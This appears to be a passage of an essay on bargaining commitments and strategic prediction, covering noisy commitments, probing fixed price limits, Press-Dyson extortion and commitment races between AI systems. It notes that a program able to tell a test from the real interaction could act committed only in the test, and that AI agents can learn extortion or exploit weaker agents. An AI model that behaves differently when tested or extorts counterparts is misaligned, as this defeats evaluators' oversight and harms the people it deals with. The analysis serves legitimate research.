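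A safer alternative to full trust can restore the deal. Suppose Alice can also set up the loan so that cooperation earns each of them only $10,000, but theft costs her only $25,000. She prefers this partial trust to full trust whenever the robot's cooperation rate is below 75/85, or about 88%. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88%. He still sometimes sends a robot that always steals, and Alice sometimes pays for a prediction and sometimes extends partial trust without one. If each prediction costs $2,000, Bob sends the thieving robot 8% of the time, and on average Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

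A bargainer who can commit to set odds for her moves may do better than one who can commit only to a single move. In the Commitment Game, suppose the column player commits to choosing R two-thirds of the time, and the row player can see only those odds. U and D are then equally good for him. If he settles the tie in her favor, as these models usually assume, she averages 2.33, compared with 2 from always choosing R. If he could see her actual move, she would average only 1.67 with the same plan. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) treats the power to commit to odds as a stronger advantage than the power to commit to a single action.

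This plan leaves no room for misjudgment. If the row player has to estimate the odds from a short record of her past moves, he will often conclude that she chooses R less than two-thirds of the time, and play D. If he did so in half the games, she would average only 1.33 and would have done better to choose R every time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies commitments that the other side knows only from a limited number of observations. In one of its examples, the uncertainty makes the commitment more valuable, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate. In another, the committed player's advantage disappears.

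Randomizing can also keep a useful secret from a partner who can predict only the odds of each move. If a player picks a password at random, a partner who knows only that it is random has learned nothing that would help him steal. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that when the predicted player needs privacy, predicting the odds can be better for the two players overall than predicting the actual move.

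### A commitment seen through noise

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that the first-mover advantage could disappear if the other side had even a slight chance of misreading the first move. His argument also applies to the Commitment Game. Suppose the column player chooses first, and the row player then receives a report of her choice that is correct 99% of the time.

There is no equilibrium in which she always chooses R. If he is sure that she does, he will treat any report of L as an error and play U regardless, so she can switch to L and get 3 instead of 2. If he is sure that she chooses L, he will treat any report of R as an error and play D, so she gains nothing by choosing R. In both cases he ignores the report, even though it is almost always right. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore the original one, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

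The economist Giovanni Maggi extended the result in 1999 to two firms that choose how much to produce from a continuous range. Normally, the firm that moves first can commit to a large output and make the other cut back. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) restates Maggi's finding that with noisy observation, in every equilibrium without randomizing, the leader produces only what it would if both firms moved at once. The paper then shows that in its own version of the game, the leader keeps an advantage when the noise is small enough.

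Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In the Commitment Game with 99% accurate reports, there is an equilibrium in which the column player chooses R about 99.5% of the time. The row player plays U when the report is R. When it is L, he plays D about 51% of the time and U otherwise. He has to take a report of L seriously because she does sometimes choose L. She averages 1.99, almost the 2 she would get if her commitment were perfectly visible, and he averages about 0.995.

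*Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) describes another explanation, by Werner Güth, Georg Kirchsteiger and Klaus Ritzberger. They argue that the first-mover outcome survives because it is "essential", meaning that if the game's payoffs change slightly, there is still an equilibrium close to the old one. A little noise changes the average payoff from each pair of strategies only slightly, so this condition is met.

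In the Commitment Game, the equilibrium that favors the column player disappears once reports are wrong more than a quarter of the time. She can gain from choosing R only if it makes the row player at least 50 percentage points more likely to play U, and reports that unreliable cannot change his behavior that much.

With less noise, theory allows him either to ignore the reports or to mostly trust them. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a way of choosing between equilibria, and it favors trust. In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability* (2000), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller had people play three versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, each with a different signal quality. Among experienced players, they found no support for the prediction that noise destroys the first mover's advantage.

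The same difficulty arises when the second mover can see perfectly but has to pay to look. If he is sure what the first mover has done, he won't pay, and if he won't pay, the first mover has no reason to commit. John Morgan and Felix Várdy tested this in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004). First movers kept most of their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Second movers also looked less often as the cost rose, although in the mixed equilibrium the cost should not have changed how often they looked, just as Alice tests the assistant equally often at $1,000 and at $7,000.

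People therefore seem to respond to visible commitments more readily than Bagwell's equilibrium implies, at least when the commitments are easy to see. But this result does not extend to every kind of contest. Morgan and Várdy proved in a 2007 theoretical paper that when rivals compete for a prize by exerting effort, even a small cost of observing the leader's effort can eliminate the value of committing first.

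### Real and false commitments

Better prediction reduces both of these problems for a bargainer who is truly committed, because it makes errors rarer and may make looking easier. It hurts a bargainer who only pretends to be committed. Suppose the column player tells the row player that she is bound to choose R. The table shows her payoff, which depends on whether this is true and whether he believes her.

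| | He takes her word | He does not believe her | He predicts her accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She is really bound to R** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **She is bluffing and will choose L** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Accurate prediction helps a bargainer who is really bound, because the worst that can happen to her is that he doesn't believe her, and accurate prediction prevents that. It would hurt her only if she were bluffing, since she would lose her chance of getting 3.

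Accurate prediction can even stop a threat before anyone makes it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that would cost both him and an AI system that trades stocks at least $150 million. The system can stop the virus by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a system that decides only then will pay. The researcher foresees this and attacks. If the system would refuse, he foresees that too and does not attack. A less accurate researcher might wrongly expect payment and attack, and both would lose at least $150 million.

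This protection works only if the predictor has studied the same player it will later face. Kovařík and colleagues point out that someone could hand over false source code, or change the code after sharing it. A program that can tell a test from the real interaction could also act committed only in the test. In each case, the predictor would mistake a bluff for a commitment, and its confidence would make the bluff more effective.

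The results also depend on the assumption that the predictor always plays a best response to what it has learned, which Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge limits how widely their findings apply. The omniscient driver yields only because he would rather yield than crash. If he had bound himself beforehand to go straight whatever he foresaw, and the other driver knew it, she would do better to yield.

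## How can a stronger counterpart exploit a fixed commitment it has learned?

A seller who knows that a buyer can't go above $16,000 has no reason to ask for more. But she can use his commitment against him, because she knows that he would pay $16,000, and she may also know what the commitment leaves out and how he will apply it next time.

### When the limit becomes the price

The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, but his bet with a third party costs him money if he pays more than $16,000. The bet doesn't discourage him from raising his offer up to that price. A seller who knows about the bet and would take $14,000 can therefore ask for $16,000 and refuse to go lower. The buyer will pay it if he expects her to keep refusing.

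The buyer would have done better against this seller with a lower limit. But if the seller had needed at least $17,000, a higher limit would have been better, because the $16,000 limit would have ruled out a sale that suited them both. Suppose the seller always asks for the most the buyer can pay, and the buyer thinks these two minimums are equally likely.

| Buyer's limit | His gain if her minimum is $14,000 | His gain if her minimum is $17,000 | Average |
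|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Just over $14,000 | almost $6,000 | $0 | almost $3,000 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Just over $17,000 | almost $3,000 | almost $3,000 | almost $3,000 |

Any of the three limits is better than no limit against a seller this skilled. But $16,000 is the worst of the three, because it is too high for one seller and too low for the other.

### Finding the limit by trial

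A seller who doesn't know the limit may be able to find it. Suppose a company regularly buys similar machines through a program that accepts any price up to a fixed limit, which could be anywhere from $0 to $20,000. The seller asks for $10,000, the middle of the range. Whether the program accepts or refuses, she has ruled out half the possible limits. She then asks for the middle of what remains. If the limit is $16,000, the tests go as follows, to the nearest dollar:

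| Test | Price asked | Answer | Where the limit must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | Accepts | $10,000–$20,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | Accepts | $15,000–$20,000 |
| 3 | $17,500 | Refuses | $15,000–$17,500 |
| 4 | $16,250 | Refuses | $15,000–$16,250 |
| 5 | $15,625 | Accepts | $15,625–$16,250 |
| 6 | $15,938 | Accepts | $15,938–$16,250 |
| 7 | $16,094 | Refuses | $15,938–$16,094 |
| 8 | $16,016 | Refuses | $15,938–$16,016 |
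| 9 | $15,977 | Accepts | $15,977–$16,016 |
| 10 | $15,996 | Accepts | $15,996–$16,016 |
| 11 | $16,006 | Refuses | $15,996–$16,006 |

Eleven halvings reduce a $20,000 range to just under $10 ($20,000 ÷ 2,048), and four more would bring it below $1. In this example, she loses five sales during the search, and she can make up for them only if enough deals follow.

The seller may need fewer tests than that. Schelling observed that a bargainer can rarely take a convincing stand on an arbitrary number, because nobody will see why he would refuse a slightly different one. Bargainers therefore tend to commit to round figures or to principles such as profit sharing. If the seller expects the limit to be a multiple of $1,000, she can find it in at most five tests.

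A buyer who notices that the seller is testing him can mislead her by refusing prices he could afford. His bet allows this because it penalizes him only for paying too much. The company's program can't mislead her this way because it is committed to accepting some prices as well as refusing others.

### Undoing the commitment

A counterpart can also try to remove the commitment. Schelling describes how the seller might buy out the third party to the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him, say, $200 to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Once the third party accepts, the buyer is again free to pay up to $20,000, and the seller can press for that price.

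The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people, so that she would have to track down and pay all of them. Schelling also imagines firms that specialize in holding such contracts. Their business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so no single offer could tempt them.

The stronger counterpart might instead argue that the commitment doesn't apply. If a union has pledged to accept no raise smaller than the growth in productivity, management can point out that "productivity" has several meanings. Once union members can't tell whether their leaders have kept the pledge, it no longer binds the leaders. Schelling notes that a negotiator who is ready to concede may welcome such an argument, since it lets him give way without seeming to break his word.

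Management can get around a union's wage commitment by changing the terms being negotiated. If the union has committed itself to $2 an hour, management can offer $1.80 plus benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage. It may also ask for secret talks, since leaders who have staked their reputation on a public demand lose little by abandoning it in private.

If a commitment is a threat, the other side can stay just below the point that triggers it. Someone who has promised a drastic response to a serious violation may have no good response to a long series of small ones. Schelling's remedy is to divide the threat too, with a small penalty for each violation. A donor who can't credibly threaten to end all aid can cut it slightly after each misuse of funds.

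He also recommends defining a threat precisely and tying it to visible acts, because any room for judgment gives both sides an excuse not to carry it out. But precise terms also let a capable counterpart see exactly which acts the threat doesn't cover.

### Costs the commitment doesn't cover

The buyer's bet covers only the price of the house. Suppose the seller agrees to $16,000 on condition that the buyer also pays $4,000 for her garden shed, which is worth $200 to him. He gains $4,000 on the house and loses $3,800 on the shed. This leaves him $200 better off than with no deal, so he accepts. She receives $20,000 in all, and he does not have to pay the forfeit.

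He could instead bet that he won't pay her more than $16,000 in total. She might then take out the furnace, skip repairs or delay the handover. Each of these shifts a cost to him without raising the amount he pays her.

A counterpart may also be able to change the figure that sets the limit. In an example from *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), a person tells a bidding program what an item is worth to him, and the program may bid at most 40% of that figure. If the item is worth $100 and the best bid is $50, he reports a value of $125, and the cap rises from $40 to $50. Dube tested a cap of this kind on language models from five providers and found that, with every model, users could do better by inflating their reports.

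In Dube's example, the program's own user gets around the cap. An outsider who controls the figure the cap is based on could do the same. If a buyer has committed to paying at most 80% of a house's appraised value, a seller who pushes the appraisal from $20,000 to $25,000 raises the buyer's limit from $16,000 to $20,000.

### Extortion by a fixed strategy

In each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. For decades, the best-known strategy for this game was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

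Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal division. She decides how many times larger her gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 will be than his. If she chooses three, she can use the following probabilities, which depend only on the previous round:

| Previous round | Her chance of cooperating next | Change in her cooperation | Her points above 1, minus three times his |
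|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from her last move to her chance of cooperating in the next round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game this change must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column averages zero too. Her average gain above 1 is therefore three times his, however he plays.

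If he always defects, both get 1. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him about 1.91 and her about 3.73. Under mutual cooperation, each would get 3. She can't raise the factor without limit, because as it grows, his best score falls toward 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson simulated a player who kept making small changes to his strategy that improved his own score against an extorter with an extortion factor of five. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

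A player who understands the scheme can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the other player will offer better terms. This turns the game into an ultimatum, which can work only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he only loses points by refusing. In this game, a program that follows four fixed probabilities and doesn't model its opponent can therefore extort a much more capable player who does model his.

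A better memory doesn't help him either. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only the last round. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a 2012 online discussion, Press passes on the economist Drew Fudenberg's explanation that in a repeated game, the past matters to a player only if the opponent reacts to it.

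People resist extortion more than these theoretical players do. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzes the data, the subjects were biology students who played 60 rounds without being told what kind of opponent they had. The stricter extortioner enforced a factor of three. The extortionate programs outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even though this reduced their own earnings.

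*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported the opposite ranking. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that Hilbe's subjects may have had too little chance to learn that cooperating paid them better. If so, resistance to extortion may fade with experience.

Resistance also fails if the extorter has another reason to stay ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played each other for 49 rounds, and some could win a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. The extorters earned less than generous players from the game itself, but more once the bonus was included.

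Extortion also pays better when the extorter is the stronger player. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 more powerful players in one treatment behaved extortionately. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other powerful players and their partners both averaged 22.1. The players chose their own behavior, so some of the difference may reflect which partners they had.

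In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people who tried to extort succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

AI agents can discover extortion through training. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents that take into account how their opponents learn. These agents learned extortion strategies similar to Press and Dyson's when they played simpler learners, but moved toward cooperation when they played each other.

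### Steering a player who learns

Even if a bargainer has no fixed limit because he learns from experience, he may learn in a predictable way, and a counterpart who knows how he learns can plan around it.

Computer scientists often study "no-regret" learners. Over many rounds, such a learner does almost as well on average as if he had played the best single action throughout against the same opposing moves. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions, an opponent can get practically as much from any such learner as she could by publicly committing to the best probabilities for choosing her moves. She can get more against some common learning rules.

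In their example, she chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Her payoff comes first in each cell. The learner's payoff in the top left cell is 0.1 here, whereas Deng and colleagues use a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She wants to play Bottom while he plays Right. But if he expects Bottom more than half the time, he prefers to play Mid, which makes her lose 2. She can get at most 0 by committing to fixed odds.

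Now suppose he always plays the column that would have earned him the most so far. She plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The table shows what each column would have earned him in total.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

He plays Left for about 550 rounds, until Left's total has dropped to Right's, and then switches to Right. Mid is now his best reply in every round, but it did so badly early on that he never chooses it before the game ends. She earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. He earns 0, and he can't tell from his record that anything went wrong, because no single column would have earned him more.

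He could protect himself by checking, for each action, whether another would have done better in the rounds when he played it. In the rounds when he played Right, Mid would have earned him 450 more. A learner who keeps this kind of regret low for every action has "no swap regret", and researchers know how to convert an ordinary no-regret rule into one with this property. Deng and colleagues proved that against such a learner, she can't do better in the long run than by committing to fixed odds, which still gives her the full advantage of moving first. The same limit applies against an ordinary no-regret learner if he has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

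In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, for a broad class of known learning rules, no efficient method for steering the learner can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff, unless P = NP. This gives a learner little protection, because the result concerns the hardest games and near-optimal plans. In the game above, for example, she needs to change her move only once. They also show that in zero-sum games she can get close to the best result by playing her best response to the learner's current move probabilities in each round, provided she can compute those probabilities efficiently.

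### Beating predictable habits

Some habits are so regular that a player can exploit them without knowing the rules of the game. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) studied games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The exploiter sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won, while the opponent knows the rules and follows a fixed habit.

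Some gamblers believe that an outcome is "due" if it hasn't come up for a while. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player acts on this belief by always choosing the move that beats whatever his opponent has played least often. By varying her moves for eight rounds, his opponent can learn that he plays rock when scissors is her least-played move and paper when rock is, while leaving scissors as her least-played move at the end. From the ninth round on, she plays paper every time. Scissors stays "due", so he keeps playing rock and loses every round.

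Blum and Dutz also show how to beat players who respond to the last move they saw, and players who repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. One general method resembles the search for the buyer's limit. The exploiter lists every combination of habit and rules that fits what she has seen, and predicts whatever most of them imply. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list.

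The stronger player's method fails against an opponent who always plays the same move, because his behavior gives her no clue about what beats it. But anyone who knows the rules would beat him easily. He is better protected if he randomizes in a way that keeps his regret low, which can hold her average payoff to about zero in these games, however well she knows his method.

### Which remedies survive accurate prediction

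The buyer could tell the seller that he has a limit but keep the amount secret. She would then have to weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the sale. But secrecy is useless if she can predict what he would do at each price. It also makes his commitment less believable, because she can't check the limit.

The buyer could reveal only partial information about his limit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that a more capable AI agent may find a flaw in another agent's behavior and build its strategy around it. The safeguards they list include cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. In principle, the buyer could use similar methods to prove that his limit is below $17,000 without giving the exact figure. This would make the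 limit credible, but it wouldn't stop the seller from predicting the figure or finding it by trial and error.

An expiry date reduces the damage from a badly chosen limit, because a buyer who has ruled out a worthwhile deal can make it later. But a seller who knows the date can also wait. If the bet lapses in a month and she expects to get $18,000 from him afterward, $2,000 more than she could get now, it is worth her while to wait at a cost of $300. An expiry date known to the other side is therefore safe only if waiting would cost that side more than it would gain.

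Regularly replacing the limit can also hinder probing. If the company sets an unrelated new limit after every five purchases, the seller can narrow a $20,000 range only to $625 in five tests before having to start again. But a company that can change its limit at will can also raise it under pressure, so someone else has to control the changes.

A random limit can still help a buyer when the seller can predict the odds but not the outcome of the draw. Suppose the deal is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and a random draw sets his limit at $18,000 with a one-in-five chance and at $15,000 otherwise. If the seller's minimum is $14,000, asking for $15,000 earns her $1,000, while asking for $18,000 earns her $800 on average. She asks for $15,000, and he gains $5,000. If her minimum is $17,000, she asks for $18,000, and he gains $400 on average, whereas a fixed limit of $15,000 would have gained him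 nothing.

If the two minimums are equally likely, he averages $2,700. A fixed limit of $15,000 would have given him $2,500, but one just over $17,000 would have given him almost $3,000. The random rule therefore doesn't beat a well-chosen fixed one here. It mainly helps against probing, because a seller needs many tests at the same price to estimate how likely he is to accept it.

If she could predict the draw itself, she would ask for $18,000 whenever he was going to accept it. With a minimum of $14,000, she would reduce his average gain from $5,000 to $4,400. Random limits are also hard to make credible. When the draw requires him to refuse $18,000, he would still rather pay it than lose the house, and she can't tell from one refusal whether he is following the odds. He needs someone else to make the draw and enforce it.

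A conditional commitment, which sets out in advance how the buyer will respond to different moves, can work even if the seller predicts it perfectly. He could commit to pay at most $16,000 in total, minus the cost of any repairs and of anything she removes. If she foresees that he will deduct the furnace, she has no reason to take it. However, every condition adds a term to define, measure and argue about.

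Tit-for-tat is a conditional commitment. Press and Dyson point out that it belongs to the same family as their extortion strategies, with an extortion factor of one. It forces the two long-run scores to be equal, so even an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly can get at most 3 points a round, by cooperating.

Some other fixed strategies give an extorter a reason to moderate her demands. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) calls them "unbending". In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), an extorter facing one such strategy, found by a machine-learning algorithm, earns less as she raises her extortion factor, so her best choice is a factor of one, which gives an equal split. This result compares only strategies from the extortion family, so a counterpart free to use any strategy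 might still find a better one. It also requires an extorter who notices that she is losing points and adjusts. If she doesn't, the unbending player loses points by holding firm and gains nothing in return.

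## What happens when the stronger side can commit too?

The omniscient driver in Chicken yields because he is still free to swerve. If he can bind himself too, each driver wants to throw away the steering wheel before finding out what the other has done. This is called a commitment race. Both drivers may commit without knowing that the other has, and crash.

### Committing without looking

Suppose the two drivers decide at the same moment whether to lock their wheels, and neither can see the other's choice. A driver who doesn't lock the wheel will yield, so the payoffs are those of ordinary Chicken.

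If he locks his wheel with probability q, she averages 4 − 3q by locking hers and 3 − q by leaving it free. These are equal when q is one-half, so when both drivers in Chicken play randomly, each locks half the time. They then crash a quarter of the time and average 2.5 each. Each would get 3 if they could agree to leave their wheels free and yield.

A worse crash makes locking rarer. If crashing were worth −96 instead of 1, each driver would lock only about 1% of the time. But this assumes that each driver knows how likely the other is to lock. If crashing is worth 1 again and each believes the other will yield 60% of the time, locking seems to be worth 2.8 on average and yielding 2.6, so both lock and get 1.

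Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, stresses in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that very capable agents can end up in a fight that both regret, because each chose the best strategy given what it believed about the other.

### Bullies and cowards

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who weigh only the consequences of their present options, ignoring how those options came about, are especially prone to such races. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to a credible threat when that is the less harmful choice, even if the other side created the danger on purpose.

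Concern for reputation can keep a bargainer from giving in to threats. Even a coward may refuse to give a school bully his lunch money if paying once would mean paying every day. But when the stakes are high enough, or nobody else is watching, reputation no longer prevents him from giving in, and whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

An agent that works out another's commitment before choosing its own has in effect moved second, even if the other has not yet acted. A strong predictor may therefore want to commit before it has thought much about its counterpart. All sides would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each side gains by committing early, when it knows least.

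Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullying, but define it differently. Suppose they later have to divide 100 hours on a shared computer. The first could use all 100 hours, the second at most 50, and every usable hour is worth the same. Two well-known standards of fairness disagree about this case:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each system 50 hours.
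- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use. Here that is two-thirds, or about 67 hours for the first system and 33 for the second.

If the first system insists on 67 hours and the second on 50, their demands total 117 hours. Each treats the other as a bully and punishes it, and neither can stop doing so.

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more exposed to this than people, because changing a program's code can bind it more firmly than an oath binds a person. He argues that the stakes justify much more thought, but does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

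### Should the less capable side win?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory, replied in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two people can split $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then average slightly less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought. The table extends his rule to larger demands.

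| Demand | Highest chance of agreement | Demander's average | Yudkowsky's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Making the demand earlier gains nothing, because it doesn't change these odds. Yudkowsky distrusts any theory in which the player who moves "logically first" gets $9, especially if it implies that the computationally weaker player should win. He had argued in a 2009 discussion that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. In his view, such an agent responds to offers it wants to encourage and ignores threats it doesn't.

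Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he doubted that the AI systems people actually build would be that rational. Most experts would describe rationality as a theory that weighs only consequences, and an AI system might acquire such a theory through its design or early in training.

There is now some evidence that training can push a model that way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that one kind of multi-agent training made the language model Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause. This matters for threats because, as Soares and Fallenstein show, causal decision theory recommends paying the researcher once he has released his virus, although beforehand it recommends building a system that would refuse.

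Wei Dai, who proposed an alternative called updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle. He could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general rule.

Another commenter argued that understanding, rather than speed, wins the race. Every commitment gives up flexibility, but an agent that predicts well loses less because it can tell which commitments it won't regret. On this view, stronger agents will usually beat weaker ones. Kokotajlo agreed that understanding matters but denied that it always brings power. If an ignorant agent commits to "my plan or war", and a better-informed one foresees this and fears war, the ignorant agent gets its plan.

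Their disagreement depends on how fearful the better-informed agent is. Understanding helps it choose good commitments, but also makes it easier to exploit if it always gives in to commitments it foresees.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

In Soares and Fallenstein's demand game, a person writes 9 because she expects the program to foresee it and write 1. The program could adopt a policy of not rewarding this. It gives up some money whenever someone writes 9 anyway, so the policy is profitable only if enough people know about it and write 5 instead.

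Suppose everyone who knows the policy writes 5 and everyone else writes 9.

| Program's response to a 9 | Person who writes 9 averages | Program averages from that person | Policy pays if this many people know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | $9 | $1 | (no refusal) |
| Always refuses | $0 | $0 | More than 20% |
| Gives way slightly less than 5/9 of the time | Almost $5 | About $0.56 | More than about 10% |

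A strong predictor can therefore gain by refusing even when most people have never heard of its policy. Yudkowsky's partial refusal requires fewer people to know about the policy and leaves the uninformed much better off.

However, the program has to keep to the policy. Once it predicts a 9, it earns $1 by giving way and nothing by refusing. A program that always plays a best response to its prediction will therefore give way, and people who understand this will keep writing 9.

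Whether the weaker side would know about the policy in time is harder to settle. The person in Soares and Fallenstein's example doesn't understand how the program works and can't run a model of it. She has only heard that it predicts very well, which doesn't show whether it gives way to what it predicts. An announcement wouldn't be enough either, since a program that secretly gives way would also benefit if she believed that it refuses. Before she commits, she needs a record of past refusals or an inspector she trusts.

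In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described what can happen when someone forgets this knowledge. One of two people on an island has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him force the other to work for him. The other frees herself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. One day he forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless she hands over a coconut. She refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to become a person who ignores threats and still irrational to ignore this one.

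A bargainer with a policy of refusal can also face a counterpart who has a policy. DiGiovanni points out that someone who commits to a fair division is deliberately not adjusting to the other side's demand, and so has no strong reason to expect the other side to adjust to his. The other side may have reasoned that most people accept a large demand if it is unconditional. Fair commitments solve the problem only if the other side adjusts to them or makes compatible ones.

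Yudkowsky has suggested a fallback for people who disagree about what is fair. Each side lists deals it would accept, starting with the one it thinks fair and getting steadily worse for both sides. If the first deal is worth 100 to each, the next might be worth 98 to the side making the list and 99 to the other, and the one after that 96 and 98. The two sides move down their lists until they reach a deal both accept. Neither side gains by pushing for more, because every concession also leaves the side receiving it a little worse off.

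DiGiovanni objects that a counterpart may decline to take part in a safer procedure. If it expects the other side to back down anyway, it may fear that the procedure will only encourage larger demands. The other side would have to promise credibly not to demand more because of the fallback, and such a promise is hard to check because it depends on what that side would have demanded without the fallback.

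### A weaker side that cannot understand the refusal

Refusing can deter only someone whose demand depends on the refusal. If a person would write 9 whatever she heard, the program loses $1 by refusing her and gains nothing, so a program that meets only people like her does best to take the dollar. A real inability to understand can therefore protect the weaker side, as Schelling thought it could against threats.

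Committing to a fixed move is a crude protection. In 2009 Yudkowsky compared a player who does this to a piece of cardboard with a move written on it. Such a player does move first but can't adapt, so two players who always write 9 get nothing from each other.

Yudkowsky also asked who had written on the cardboard. A clever company might send a simple program that always demands $9 because it expects a strong predictor to give way. The predictor then has reason to refuse, since the company can learn from a refusal even though the program can't.

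The predictor would then have to distinguish players who are simple from those who only pretend to be. If it can't, it has to treat them alike. In the demand game, refusing every 9 is worthwhile once just over 20% of people know about the policy and respond to it. The rest, who may be unable to understand it, then get nothing, whereas under the partial refusal they would still average almost $5. How well a limited player does depends on how many others could be pretending and on whether the stronger side refuses all such demands or only some.

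### Refusing to predict

The stronger side can use strategic ignorance too. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed that a driver in Chicken wear a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to remove his steering wheel, because the other won't see it. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because the wearer binds himself to act on his prior beliefs, hoping the other driver will notice and adapt.

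*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a similar solution for very advanced AI, which was to avoid simulating the other side until after committing. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

This defense requires the weaker party to believe that a system able to predict her has chosen not to, which she cannot easily confirm. If she wrongly thinks it has predicted her, she will still commit, and the system will not see her do it.

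### Choosing a policy before any information arrives

An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before it learned anything about its present situation. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus example, refusing is the better policy because it prevents the attack, so an updateless agent refuses even after it sees the virus. It acts as though it might exist only in the researcher's prediction, where its answer decides whether he attacks.

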